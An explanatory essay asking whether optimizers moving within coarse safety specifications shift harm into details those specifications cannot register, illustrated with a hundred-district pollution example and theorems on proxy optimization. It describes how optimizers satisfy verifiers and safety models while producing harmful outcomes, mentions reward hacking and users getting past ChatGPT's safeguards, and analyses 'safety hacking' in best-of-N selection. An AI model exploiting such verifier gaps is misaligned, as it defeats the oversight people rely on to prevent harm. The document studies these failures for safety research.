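# Do optimizers move harm below the resolution of a safety specification?

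## What a coarse safety specification leaves open

A safety specification is a formal statement of which outcomes of an AI system's actions are acceptable. It uses the variables of a world model, a mathematical description of how those actions change the world, so it can limit only the quantities that the model represents. Many of these quantities are summaries, such as a population's average exposure to a pollutant or the total load on a power grid. Many different situations can have the same summary value, and some may be far worse than others.

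The gap matters most when an optimizer chooses the plan. An optimizer searches many plans and keeps those that score best on some objective. According to the relocation argument, optimizing under coarse limits selects for plans whose harm falls in details that the limits leave out, or on small groups whose harm is hidden by an average. According to the coarse-bound view, limits on summary measures usually limit harm at finer scales too.

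### A guarantee relative to a model

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues proposed a family of designs that rest on a safety specification. They object that under current practice, testers can miss serious failures. Testers evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users still found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release. For AI systems that could do great damage, they want quantitative guarantees on a par with the certification of aircraft and nuclear power plants.

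The design has three parts. The world model takes a state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. Using a set allows for uncertainty that the modellers cannot express as probabilities. The safety specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each policy (a rule the AI system uses to pick its actions), given a world model. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system counts as guaranteed safe if the result lies in a permissible range. In the strongest case, the verifier formally proves that the system will always satisfy the specification. If it cannot, it may give an upper bound on the probability of a violation. The AI system's outputs are released only if the verifier approves them.

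All of this holds relative to the world model, and Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to calculate how much that weakens the guarantee. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the verifier has proved that a policy meets the specification over n steps. Then one should believe that the policy meets it in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand and a hundred steps, that is about 90 percent. This calculation accounts for mistakes in the model's predictions but not for harm outside the specification, which a policy can cause even when there is no modelling error and it satisfies the specification in the real world.

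Dalrymple and colleagues require the model to describe the world at a granularity "sufficient for expressing the safety specifications". They add in a footnote that more abstract states may make some specifications easier to express and verification more tractable, but may also reduce accuracy. This requirement does not ensure that the specification covers everything people would count as harm. Under their definition of a guaranteed-safe system, the model must also cover all future effects "relevant to the safety specification", so the wording of the specification determines which effects are relevant.

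They know that specifications are hard to write, and they rank them on a scale from no specification at all, through hand-written rules for a few tractable properties, to a specification that completely encodes everything humans might want in all contexts. Every specification below the top of the scale leaves out something that matters to people. In one of their examples, a "climate agent" proposes geoengineering schemes that must keep the climate system stable and the ecosystem healthy. If engineers defined a stable climate as a permitted range for global mean temperature, two schemes that led to the same mean temperature would both pass or both fail, even if they led to very different rainfall over one country.

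The idea has since become a funded research programme, with altered aims, at ARIA, a British government research agency. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's thesis of May 2026, Ammann judges that timely international agreement on this kind of gatekeeper has become less likely, and makes cybersecurity the first application. Ammann also expects more to depend on the specification as the tools improve. When AI agents can search for proofs at scale, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". People must still audit whether the specification covers the right things, because a machine-checkable proof only establishes that a plan meets it.

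### Coarse variables and hidden harm

Engineers who verify hardware and software have long used coarse descriptions because detailed ones have too many states to manage. In *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (2000), Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues worked on model checking, in which a program tests whether every possible run of a design obeys a given rule. One of their cases was a Fujitsu chip design with about 350 variables, which two existing tools could not verify. Their own program automatically simplified 144 of the variables and helped them find a subtle error in the design.

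Their definition of a simplification works equally well for safety specifications. A simplification is a map h that sends each detailed state d to a coarse value h(d), and two detailed states d and e are equivalent when h(d) = h(e). In their traffic light example, h keeps red as red and sends both green and yellow to "go". A rule about red can still be checked on the coarse values because neither green nor yellow is red, but a rule about yellow can't be, because "go" doesn't distinguish yellow from green. In their terminology, the statement "the light is red" respects h, while "the light is yellow" does not. Their theorem that a rule verified on the simplified model also holds for the detailed system assumes that every basic statement in the rule respects h.

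In the later journal version, *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Symbolic Model Checking* (2003), Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues describe abstraction as removing details "irrelevant to the property under consideration", and warn that because information is lost, a naive check of the simplified model can give wrong results. The property checked on a chip is usually the one the engineers care about. But the property formalized for an AI system acting in the world may differ from the harm people want to avoid, so a detail that is irrelevant to the property can still determine whether the harm occurs.

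With the map h, the terms of the dispute have exact meanings:

- A **coarse variable** is a quantity that summarizes many detailed states of the world in one value, such as an average. Together the coarse variables make up h.
- A **sub-state** is one of the detailed states that share the same values of all coarse variables.
- The **resolution** of a specification is the finest difference between states that its variables can register. A change from one sub-state to another with the same coarse values lies below it.
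- **Hidden harm** is harm that differs between such sub-states. In the language of Clarke and colleagues, the statement "this state is harmful" does not respect h.

A detail can fall below the specification's resolution because the world model has no variable for it, or because the model has the variable but the specification doesn't use it. In the second case, an optimizer that plans with the model can use the detail, even though the specification's limit doesn't depend on it.

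A coarse limit allows some coarse values and forbids the rest. It rules out a harm only if no harmful detailed state maps to an allowed value. In symbols, let B be the set of detailed states in which the harm occurs and A the set of allowed coarse values. Then h(d) must lie outside A for every d in B. B need only include states that some available plan could bring about, since physics or cost may already exclude the others. A single reachable harmful state that maps to an allowed value violates the condition, however rare it is among the detailed states that share that value.

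### One hundred districts

A small example puts numbers on these terms. A planner chooses how much pollution each of 100 districts will receive. The districts have equal populations, so the average over districts is also the average over people. Write x₁ to x₁₀₀ for the exposures, none of them negative. The specification caps the average at 10, which amounts to a cap of 1,000 on the total:

x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₀₀ ≤ 1,000

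Exposure has some value to the planner, because releasing pollution costs less than cleaning it up. Each unit is worth 1.0 in 99 of the districts and 1.1 in the remaining one, where filters happen to cost a little more. The planner therefore wants to make

x₁ + x₂ + … + x₉₉ + 1.1 x₁₀₀

as large as the cap permits.

A detailed state here is the full list of 100 exposures, and h maps each list to its average. Even if exposures came only in whole units from 0 to 1,000, there would be more than 10³⁰⁰ lists and only about 100,000 possible averages. This makes verification easy, since the verifier only has to add up 100 numbers. But a list with 10 in every district and a list with 9 in 99 districts and 109 in the last are sub-states of the same value, 10, because both lists add up to 1,000 (99 × 9 + 109 = 1,000).

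How exposure affects people determines whether the difference between those two lists is a hidden harm. If every unit of exposure does the same damage wherever it falls, both lists do the same total damage, and the cap limits that total exactly. But if people fall ill only where exposure exceeds 50, nobody falls ill under the even list and a whole district falls ill under the uneven one. Both lists average 10, so the cap fails the basic condition for this harm.

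The specification's author could tighten it. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss "conservative" specifications, which aim to be sufficient for safety without being necessary. But to keep every district at or below 50 using only the average, the author would have to lower the cap from 10 to 0.5, a total of 50 units across all districts. This would forbid nearly everything the planner might have wanted to do, including the harmless list with 10 everywhere, because no cap on the average can allow one list and forbid another with the same average.

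### What the optimizer adds

The basic condition concerns what could happen under a limit, but what does happen depends on how a plan is chosen from those the limit allows. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, policies or plans for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented within the system. Planning algorithms and the learning algorithms that adjust a neural network's parameters both qualify. A bottle cap does not, however well it holds water in, because the person who designed it did the searching. For the question of hidden harm, it is more convenient to use the word slightly more loosely, for any process that searches many plans and keeps the best-scoring ones. A firm whose managers look for the cheapest way to comply with an emissions rule is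 then an optimizer too.

This worry is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. *Embedded Agency* (2019) includes his 1975 remark that a pattern in past statistics is likely to break down once someone relies on it "for control purposes". The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. A coarse variable in a safety specification is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people care about. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves warn that a proxy may track harm well in normal situations but stop tracking it when used as an optimization target.

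The saying is about targets, however, and a safety specification is a limit. Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications that can be satisfied completely, in order "to relieve optimisation pressure" on them. In the district example, a total of 1,000 fully satisfies the cap, and the planner gains nothing by going lower. But the planner still uses its objective to choose among the lists that the cap allows. Any optimisation pressure therefore falls on how exposure is distributed across districts, which the cap doesn't restrict.

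Papers disagree about how much damage such pressure does. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) takes a moderate position. It argues that a proxy needs to be validated under the selection pressure it will face, but that not every proxy becomes harmful and stronger optimization does not always harm the real goal. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) is much closer to the relocation argument. It proves that a sufficiently capable agent maximizing a proxy reward causes catastrophe unless the proxy's specification contains an astronomical number of bits.

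*An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), the forerunner of the guaranteed-safe design, contains an ambitious version of the coarse-bound view. In this draft, which now carries a note calling it largely outdated, Dalrymple, writing as davidad, proposed a "Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis". It holds that for some set of features humans can understand, keeping all of them near zero is feasible and implies a high probability of existential safety. If that is right, a fairly short list of coarse limits would be enough to prevent the worst outcomes. The hypothesis does not cover lesser harms, and a specification that secured humanity's survival could still allow an exposure of 109 in one district out of a hundred.

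## The case that optimization moves harm out of view

The cap on average exposure leaves the planner free to choose between the even list and the uneven one. According to the relocation argument, the planner's objective usually decides between them, and it tends to favour the list with the hidden harm:

1. A specification limits only coarse variables. Among the plans that satisfy it, some lead to harmless sub-states and others to harmful ones.
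2. Keeping a sub-state harmless usually takes something, such as money, time, materials or lost output.
3. A plan without this care can have the same coarse values as a plan with it, so the verifier approves both.
4. What the careless plan saves can go towards the objective, so that plan scores higher.
5. An optimizer keeps the best-scoring plan that the verifier approves, so it tends to keep a careless one.

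Two of these steps are empirical claims, that taking care to avoid harm uses resources and that the optimizer can improve its score with the resources it saves by not taking care. The other steps follow from the definitions of coarse limits and optimizers. If a harmless sub-state takes the same resources as a harmful one, the argument doesn't predict which one an optimizer will choose.

An optimizer can move harm out of view without malice or deliberate deception, because an incomplete criterion can be enough to cause it. The planner in the district example has no term for illness in its objective, and it would choose the same list if exposure did people good. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) makes a similar point with a self-driving car. The designers want the car to drive safely and comfortably, but they train it to imitate human drivers, and it can get better at imitating them while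 driving less safely or comfortably.

Economists reached a similar conclusion about human workers decades ago. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) builds on two of their results. Holmström and Milgrom proved in 1991 that people with several tasks shift effort from those that are hard to measure to those that are easy to measure. Baker showed in 1992 that incentive contracts systematically distort what people do when the performance measure tracks the true objective imperfectly. For example, a caseworker who earns a bonus for each closed file may write shorter letters to clients, even if she likes them very much.

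The same 2026 paper argues that the problem grows as AI systems use more tools. It assumes that the number of ways work can go well or badly grows combinatorially with the number of tools, while designers' testing effort grows at most in proportion to it. Even counting only pairs, 10 tools give 45 combinations and 100 tools give 4,950. If this assumption is right, a growing share of what matters falls below the resolution of the tests. An optimizer then has more places to save effort, though whether doing so causes harm depends on the place.

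If harm comes from selection, a more capable planner should cause more of it. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy illustrate this with an AI agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. An agent that took random actions might cause small hiccups, but writing a change that the engineers accept would take considerable skill, and writing one that does serious damage would take even more. Hidden harm also takes skill, because the planner has to find savings that keep every coarse value within the range the verifier accepts.

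### From a small advantage to an extreme

The argument so far implies that hidden details will get worse, but not by how much. In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote that when an objective depends on only some of a system's variables, an optimizer "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may find the solution highly undesirable. He compared this to the story of King Midas, who got the golden touch he had asked for.

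The district example shows how a slight preference can lead to an extreme. A unit of exposure is worth 1.1 to the planner in the last district and 1.0 in every other. The even list, with 10 units in each district, is worth 99 × 10 + 1.1 × 10 = 1,001. Moving one unit from an ordinary district to the last one gains the planner 0.1 and leaves the total at 1,000, so the cap still holds. Each further move gains another 0.1, because a unit in the last district is worth the same however many are already there, which economists call constant returns. The planner therefore keeps moving units until the other 99 districts have none left. That takes 990 moves and adds 99 to the value.

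| List | Average exposure | Exposure in the last district | Districts above 50 | Value to the planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 everywhere | 10 | 10 | 0 | 1,001 |
| 9 in 99 districts, 109 in the last | 10 | 109 | 1 | 1,010.9 |
| All 1,000 in the last district | 10 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,100 |

The cap allows at most 1,000 units, each worth at most 1.1, so no permitted list is worth more than 1,100. The planner gains about 10 percent, and exposure in the last district rises a hundredfold.

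The size of the price difference has no effect on where the pollution ends up. If a unit in the last district were worth 1.001 instead of 1.1, the planner would still send all 1,000 units there, even though the total gain would be less than 1. The planner stops favoring the last district only when prices are exactly equal, because every list that adds up to 1,000 then scores the same. This result depends on constant returns. If each further unit were worth less than the one before, the planner could stop well short of sending all 1,000 units to one district.

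An extreme value is not necessarily harmful. Suppose that people fall ill above an exposure of 5 instead of 50. People then fall ill in all 100 districts under the even list, but in only one under the planner's preferred list. Relocation does damage only if the changes that produce savings also increase harm. This is more likely for details that somebody currently spends effort to keep safe, because an optimizer can save that effort.

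### Unmentioned attributes fall to their floors

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied the same effect in a much more general model. A human, who stands for any designer, gives an objective to a robot, which stands for any AI agent. The model has five parts:

- **Attributes.** The state of the world s is a list of L numbers, one for each thing the human cares about. Higher is better.
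- **Utility.** A function U(s) measures how good a state is for the human. It is continuous and rises whenever any attribute rises.
- **A resource constraint.** A function C(s) measures what a state costs, and a state is affordable only if C(s) ≤ 0. Cost is also continuous and also rises with every attribute, so the human can't have more of everything indefinitely.
- **Floors.** Each attribute i has a lowest possible value bᵢ. A state is feasible if it is affordable and no attribute lies below its floor.
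- **A proxy.** The robot's objective depends on only J of the attributes, where J is less than L. It is continuous and rises with each of these mentioned attributes, and it ignores the unmentioned ones.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume only three things about how the robot changes the world: it does so gradually, it passes only through feasible states, and the proxy approaches the highest value that any feasible state allows.

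Their main example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares may not exceed 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being extremely hard, so the designers put only revenue and engagement quality into the proxy. In the simulation, utility rose at first and then fell, as it did with every other pair of attributes they tried as a proxy.

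The best state for the designers has 5 of every attribute, for a utility of 20. If no attribute can fall below zero and the proxy is the sum of its two attributes, the best state for the proxy has about 7.07 each of revenue and engagement quality, and no diversity or well-being. Moving from the first state to the second raises the proxy from 10 to 14.1 and lowers utility from 20 to 14.1.

Their Theorem 1 shows that this pattern is general. If the robot's route settles at some state s*, then every unmentioned attribute is at its floor in s*. The proof is a swap:

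1. Suppose that some unmentioned attribute k is above its floor in s*.
2. Lower k by a small amount ε. The cost falls, because cost rises and falls with every attribute. The proxy stays the same, because it ignores k.
3. Use the saving to raise a mentioned attribute j by a small amount δ. Since cost is continuous, some δ is small enough for the new state to be affordable.
4. The new state is feasible and has a higher proxy value than s*. But the robot's route can only settle where the proxy has its highest feasible value, so s* can't have been the place, and no unmentioned attribute can be above its floor there.

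This is a simple version of the relocation argument, with k as the care that nobody measures. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell don't find the theorem surprising, and they point out that the final state may not be bad, since people might care so little about k that they would gladly give it up for more of j.

### How far utility can fall

Theorem 2 gives a condition under which the outcome can be arbitrarily bad. The condition is that, for every utility level u, the states that are feasible (ignoring the floors for now) and have a utility of at least u form a compact set. In this setting, a set is compact if it includes its own boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction. Loosely, moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either infeasible or worse than u.

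If this condition holds, optimizing any proxy that leaves something out can push utility arbitrarily low. Specifically, for every such proxy, every utility level u and every unmentioned attribute k, there is a threshold B such that if k's floor lies below B, optimizing the proxy eventually takes utility down to u or lower. By the theorem's converse, if compactness fails, there is a proxy that the robot can maximize while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

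The first half of the proof uses the swap again. If no affordable state has a utility of at least u while respecting the floors on every attribute except k, every feasible state already has a utility below u. Otherwise, because the set of such states is compact, one of them has the highest proxy value. From that state, if k's floor is low enough, the robot can lower k a little and use the freed resources to raise a mentioned attribute, which gives a feasible state with a higher proxy value. The robot must therefore eventually pass the highest proxy value in the set, and from then on utility is below u.

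The condition holds, for example, when each unit of resource spent on an attribute adds less value the more of that attribute there already is. Trades that were worthwhile at first then become bad, and the robot keeps making them because its proxy measures only the gain.

The low floor is as important as compactness. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell called compactness "the key criterion" in an early supplement, *Avoiding the Midas Touch* (2020), but the paper itself lists two criteria. The second, the low floor, is that at least one unmentioned attribute can fall far enough to make the situation bad before that attribute reaches its minimum.

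### From objectives to limits

These theorems are about an objective that leaves something out. A safety specification leaves something out of a limit, so any pull towards hidden harm has to come from the planner's objective. The swap still works in this setting, but it needs more conditions. Take a plan that the verifier approves, and a detail that the specification can't register. A better-scoring plan exists if:

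- the planner can worsen the detail without moving any coarse value out of its allowed range;
- doing so frees money, time or some other resource;
- spending that resource raises the objective by more than the worse detail lowers it;
- the spending also keeps every coarse value in its allowed range.

When all these conditions hold, the original plan isn't the best one available, and a thorough optimizer will replace it. It will keep replacing plans until the detail is as bad as it can get or one of the conditions fails.

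The district example meets every condition. Moving one unit of pollution from an ordinary district to the last one leaves the average at 10. The planner pays 1.0 for extra cleaning in the ordinary district and saves 1.1 on filters in the last one. The remaining 0.1 counts directly towards its objective, and keeping the money releases no further pollution.

The case is less clear for a firm that wants to deliver as many parcels as possible under a cap on the total miles its vans drive. Skipping brake checks saves money without changing the mileage. If the firm has too few vans to use up its miles, it can spend the savings on another van and deliver more parcels. If its vans already drive every mile the cap allows, another van won't increase deliveries, and worn brakes may even reduce them by causing breakdowns. But if the firm also wants profit, it gains from the savings directly, however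 tight the cap. The requirement that savings raise the score is therefore easy to meet wherever cost is part of the objective.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model also makes the less obvious assumption that any attribute can fall on its own. If a state is feasible, the same state with less of any one attribute is feasible too. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, forthcoming in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*, the philosopher Sven Neth explains what this means for a proxy chosen because of a correlation. Suppose people care only about x but measure y, because the two have usually risen and fallen together. Theorem 1 still applies, since its proof only requires the proxy to rise with y. Optimizing y drives x to its minimum, and the correlation disappears.

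A coarse variable that has always tracked fine-grained harm may stop tracking it once a planner optimizes against that variable. But this requires an available plan that separates the two, and there may not be one. When ventilation clears the air of a well-mixed room, for example, the average concentration of a pollutant and the concentration at each desk fall together. If every available plan works this way, the planner can't lower the average at the expense of any one desk.

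In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) analysed a system in which a language model writes N answers to a prompt, a safety model rejects the ones it rates as unsafe, and a reward model picks the best of the rest. They call it "safety hacking" when the chosen answer passes the safety model but violates the true standard of safety. They separate two causes. Contamination is the presence of unsafe answers among those that pass, and amplification is the increase in their chance of being chosen when the answer with the highest reward is picked.

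For a coarse specification, contamination corresponds to the harmful sub-states that share an allowed coarse value, and the relocation argument is that optimization amplifies it. Wachi and colleagues prove that as N grows, the chance of choosing an unsafe answer approaches certainty if very high rewards are sufficiently more common among the unsafe answers that pass than among the safe ones. If very high rewards are sufficiently more common among the safe answers, their bounds imply that a longer search makes an unsafe choice less likely. Their safety model makes mistakes because it learned imperfectly, whereas a coarse limit fails because it lacks a distinction, but this difference doesn't affect the proof, which uses only which answers pass and how they score. Relocation therefore requires the highest-scoring plans to be disproportionately harmful, and it isn't enough that the limit allows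 a harmful sub-state. The reason to expect the highest-scoring plans to be disproportionately harmful is that carelessness frees resources.

### When nothing is missing

Harm can be hidden even when the specification omits no variable. The district cap, for example, counts every district's exposure in the total. It fails because it treats one more unit of exposure in the last district as cancelled by one less elsewhere. When people fall ill only above 50, that is wrong once the last district is near the threshold.

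*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for objectives. It starts from the attributes model but lets the proxy rise with every attribute that people care about. The proxy can differ from true utility only in how it trades the attributes off against each other. In one example, true utility is 2a + b and the proxy is a + 2b. Depending on what is feasible, the proxy may favour states with a lot of b where people would prefer more of a.

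Their theorem for this case concerns efficient states, in which no attribute can rise unless another falls. Suppose the feasible combinations of attributes are bounded, and choose a utility level η below the best possible. Some proxy of this kind leads to an outcome at or below η if and only if at least one efficient state has a utility that low. In their example, an agent runs a restaurant, where cheaper ingredients allow more meals. Its objective rises with both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, but it may still end up serving as many meals as it can to customers who are not satisfied at all.

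Cross and colleagues acknowledge that they show only that such proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce one. Unlike a proxy that omits some attributes, one that covers them all also guarantees at least an efficient outcome. For safety specifications, the result means that including a variable for every detail is not enough if the specification sums those variables with the wrong weights. Dalrymple and colleagues accept the general worry and conclude that a specification may need to be highly accurate to stay reliable when a system is good at planning.

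### Neth's two objections to compactness

Neth agrees that optimizing a proxy often goes wrong, but argues that compactness is a poor account of when it does. His standard example has two attributes, x and y, which could be happiness and beauty. True utility is x + y, and neither attribute can fall below 0. The resource constraint is

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

so each further unit of an attribute costs twice as much as the one before. The best feasible state splits the budget evenly. Then 2ˣ = 10, which gives x = y ≈ 3.32 and a utility of about 6.64.

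If the proxy is x alone, optimization drives y to its floor of 0, as Theorem 1 predicts. Since 2⁰ = 1, this leaves 19 for 2ˣ, so x = log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25. True utility therefore ends at about 4.25, wherever the process began. That is a loss of about 1.75 from a start at (3, 3), where utility is 6, and a gain of about 0.25 from a start at (2, 2), where utility is 4.

The example satisfies compactness, yet optimizing the proxy from (2, 2) raises true utility. Neth's first objection is that compactness is therefore too weak to explain the failure. Theorem 2 guarantees a loss only if the floor is low enough, and here the floor of 0 on y is too high. If the floor were −10, the optimizer would push y all the way down to it, but x would rise only from about 4.25 to 4.32, because the whole drop in y frees less than one unit of the budget. True utility would end near −5.7.

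The second objection is that compactness is too strong, because it excludes every utility function with a lower bound. If utility can never fall below some number m, then every affordable state has a utility of at least m. The set of these states isn't compact, because attributes can be lowered without limit and the state stays affordable. But proxies can still fail when utility has a lower bound. Neth shows this by putting x + y through an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1. This keeps the ranking of states the same, and the optimizer of x ends in the same corner as before. Someone who starts at (3, 3) still loses, with utility falling from about 0.998 to 0.986. Since compactness no longer holds, however, Theorem 2 no longer guarantees such losses for every proxy.

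Neth proposes two conditions in its place. **Minimal Balance** holds if at least one unmentioned attribute is above its floor in every feasible state with the highest true utility. By Theorem 1, every unmentioned attribute is at its floor at the proxy's optimum, so under Minimal Balance that optimum can't have the highest true utility. Neth supports the condition with an analogy to bargaining. If the attributes were parties dividing a fixed budget, a good settlement would leave something for at least one party that had no representative in the negotiations.

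Minimal Balance can fail. For example, if true utility is x + 2y and the constraint is x + y ≤ 5, each unit of x given up allows one more unit of y, which is worth twice as much. An optimizer with y as its proxy drives x to its minimum, which is what people would have wanted.

Missing the best possible state is not in itself a disaster, as the start at (2, 2) shows. **Actual Balance** therefore compares the outcome with the starting point. It holds if some unmentioned attribute starts above its floor and the starting state is better than every feasible state in which that attribute is at its floor. If optimization then settles on a final state, that state must be worse than the starting one. The condition holds from (3, 3), because no feasible state with y = 0 is worth more than 4.25, but it fails from (2, 2).

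Neth's example of Actual Balance is a university department that measures its research by the number of papers it publishes. Publishing many more papers might be worthwhile even if each were somewhat less significant. But if the papers had the least possible significance, the department would be worse off than it is today, however many it published.

Actual Balance is the more useful of the two conditions for a safety specification, since people deciding whether to use an AI system's plan will usually compare it with not using it. It is also quite demanding, because the present state has to be better than every feasible state in which the hidden attribute is at its floor, including states where everything else has improved enormously. This is plausible if the attribute is breathable air, but much less so if it is the appearance of a single road. Neth defends the condition by arguing that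 the world is already somewhat well-rounded, so there is often some reason for the way things are, and people who can't measure everything that matters shouldn't change it radically. Whether this is true of a given hidden detail is an empirical question that can't be settled within the model.

The starting point also matters in the district example. The cap limits the worst case there, because exposures can't be negative and so no district can receive more than 1,000 units. If people fall ill above 50 units and the planner starts from the even list, moving to its preferred list makes things worse, because people in one district fall ill where nobody was ill before. But if two ordinary districts already receive 500 units each, moving everything to the last district reduces the number of districts with illness from two to one.

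### An end point without a timetable

These results all describe where optimization finishes. As Neth stresses, they imply nothing about how quickly it gets there without added assumptions about the route, and the route can make a large difference before optimization finishes.

Starting again from (2, 2), one optimizer might first raise x to 4, which uses up the slack in the budget, since 2⁴ + 2² = 20, and raises true utility from 4 to 6. It would then trade y for x until utility falls to 4.25. Another optimizer might let y fall to 0 at once, which lowers utility from 4 to 2, and then raise x until utility reaches 4.25. The model allows both routes. Stopping early would do a great deal of good on the first route and harm on the second.

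The model also leaves out uncertainty and assumes that the optimizer controls everything that changes. Neth grants that a lack of control might keep some unmentioned attributes from reaching their floors, but he thinks it unwise to count on this. A real planner also examines only a finite number of plans, so how close it comes to the extreme depends partly on how common harmful, high-scoring plans are among them.

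## The case that coarse limits hold at finer scales

People can protect their hearing without understanding music, an example that *Safety First* repeats from Kolly and Segerie's explanation of davidad's plan. If the sound pressure level stays below 80 decibels, a listener's ears are safe whatever the orchestra plays. Sound pressure level is a coarse variable, and it can be the same for a string quartet and a vacuum cleaner. But it combines the energy of every sound that reaches the ear, and none of that energy is negative, so no single instrument can be dangerously loud while the combined level is low.

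Supporters of the coarse-bound view can give several reasons to expect other limits to work the same way. Each reason depends on a condition, and the relocation argument is strongest where that condition fails.

### A cap on a total caps every part

When no part of a total can be negative, a cap on the total also caps every part. If all districts together can receive at most 1,000 units, no single district can receive more than that. This doesn't hold for quantities that can fall below zero, because the parts can cancel out. Suppose a rule limits how far average rainfall may depart from normal. If one region gets 500 millimetres too much and an equally large one gets 500 too little, the average departure is zero. Doubling both figures leaves it at zero, so the limit doesn't bound the damage to either region.

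Markov's inequality, a basic result in probability, also limits how many districts can be badly off. For a quantity that is never negative, the share of cases at or above a level *a* is at most the average divided by *a*. In this case, if k districts each receive at least *a*, together they receive at least k × *a*. The total is at most 1,000, so k is at most 1,000 ÷ *a*.

At most 50 districts can therefore reach an exposure of 20, at most 10 can reach 100, and only one can reach 1,000. Twenty districts above the illness threshold of 50 would need more than 1,000 units in total, so the cap allows illness in at most 19. Lowering the cap lowers this number roughly in proportion, to 9 districts with an average of 5 and to one with an average of 1.

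This guarantee holds for any planner, hostile or careless. But an average over more people gives each of them weaker protection. Suppose every district has 10,000 residents and the cap applies to the average over all one million people. As before, at most 1 percent of them can reach an exposure of 1,000, but the total is now 10 million units, and arithmetic alone doesn't prevent one person from receiving all of them.

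The total harm the cap allows depends on how harm grows with exposure. If each further unit does less damage than the one before, the even list is the worst case the cap allows, and concentrating the pollution reduces the total harm. The cap is much weaker when harm grows faster than exposure. If harm is the square of exposure, the even list gives 100 × 10² = 10,000 units of harm, and putting everything in one district gives 1,000² = 1,000,000.

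Ordinary data usually stay far from the worst case that Markov's inequality describes. A supporter of the relocation argument can accept the inequality and reply that optimizers seek out extremes. The planner's preferred list put 1 percent of the districts at an exposure of 1,000, the largest share the inequality permits. The specification's author can rely on the bound only if the worst case it allows is tolerable.

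### When concentrating harm doesn't pay

The planner sent everything to one district under constant returns, but often each further unit is worth less than the one before. The first units of pollution that a factory releases may save it the most expensive cleaning, and later units save it cheaper cleaning. Suppose that x units in a district are worth

p·x − x²/200

to the planner, where p is 1.0 in 99 districts and 1.1 in the last. The best list under the cap follows in four steps:

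1. In a district that already has x units, a little more exposure is worth p − x/100 per unit.
2. In the best list, this value is the same in every district. If it were higher in one district than in another, the planner could gain by moving some pollution there.
3. Write x for the exposure in each ordinary district and y for the exposure in the last. Then 1 − x/100 = 1.1 − y/100, so y = x + 10.
4. More pollution would still be worth something to the planner, so it uses the whole cap. Then 99x + y = 1,000, which gives x = 9.9 and y = 19.9.

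Nobody falls ill under this list, which is worth about 951.5 to the planner, compared with 951 for the even list. Putting all 1,000 units in the last district, as the planner did under constant returns, would now be worth 1,100 − 5,000 = −3,900.

The result depends on how quickly returns diminish. As long as every district receives some pollution, the gap between the last district and the others equals the price difference divided by the rate at which the value of a further unit falls. Here that is 0.1 ÷ 0.01 = 10. If the value falls more slowly, the gap widens:

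| Value of x units in a district | Exposure in each of 99 districts | Exposure in the last district | Districts above 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p·x − x²/200 | 9.9 | 19.9 | 0 |
| p·x − x²/2,000 | 9 | 109 | 1 |
| p·x − x²/20,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 1 |
| p·x (constant returns) | 0 | 1,000 | 1 |

The last district passes the illness threshold when the number under x² exceeds about 800. A larger price difference has a similar effect. If a unit in the last district were worth 2.0 instead of 1.1, the planner would choose 9 and 109 even with the strongly diminishing returns of the first row. Diminishing returns always push towards spreading the harm, but they keep it below a dangerous level only if they are strong enough relative to the differences between districts.

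With equal prices and constant returns, all lists that add up to 1,000 tie for best. The planner then gains nothing by concentrating harm in particular districts or by spreading it evenly. If it picked one of these lists uniformly at random, at least one district would exceed 50 about half the time. Even slightly diminishing returns would break the tie in favour of the even list.

Increasing returns break the tie in favor of concentration. One large plant without filters may be cheaper to run than a hundred small ones. If x units in a district are worth x + x²/20,000, spreading the units evenly is worth 1,000.5 and putting them all in one district is worth 1,050. The planner then concentrates the pollution even though all the districts are identical. Whether real costs behave like this is an empirical question, and it arises in emissions markets whenever firms trade the right to pollute under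 a shared cap.

### Large harms leave traces

A broader argument also covers harms that the specification doesn't list. Great damage usually takes energy, material, money or the cooperation of many people. If the specification limits enough of these, a planner can't do great damage without pushing some coarse value out of its allowed range.

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) develop an ambitious version of this idea in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*. They want an AI system to pursue a goal while changing the world as little as possible. The system maximizes u − μR, where u measures success at the goal, R is a penalty for impact, and μ sets the weight of the penalty. They propose measuring impact with a long list of unrelated variables that describe the world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and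 the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange.

One version of the penalty compares the world with the AI system switched on and the world with it off. For every possible combination V of values, it takes the difference

|P(V given on) − P(V given off)|

and R is the largest of these differences. The variables needn't have anything to do with harm. An AI system that took over the world's industry to make paperclips would disturb many of them, whatever else it did. A plan must satisfy all these constraints at once, so Armstrong and Levinstein expect that each added variable makes it harder to find a harmful plan that disturbs none of them.

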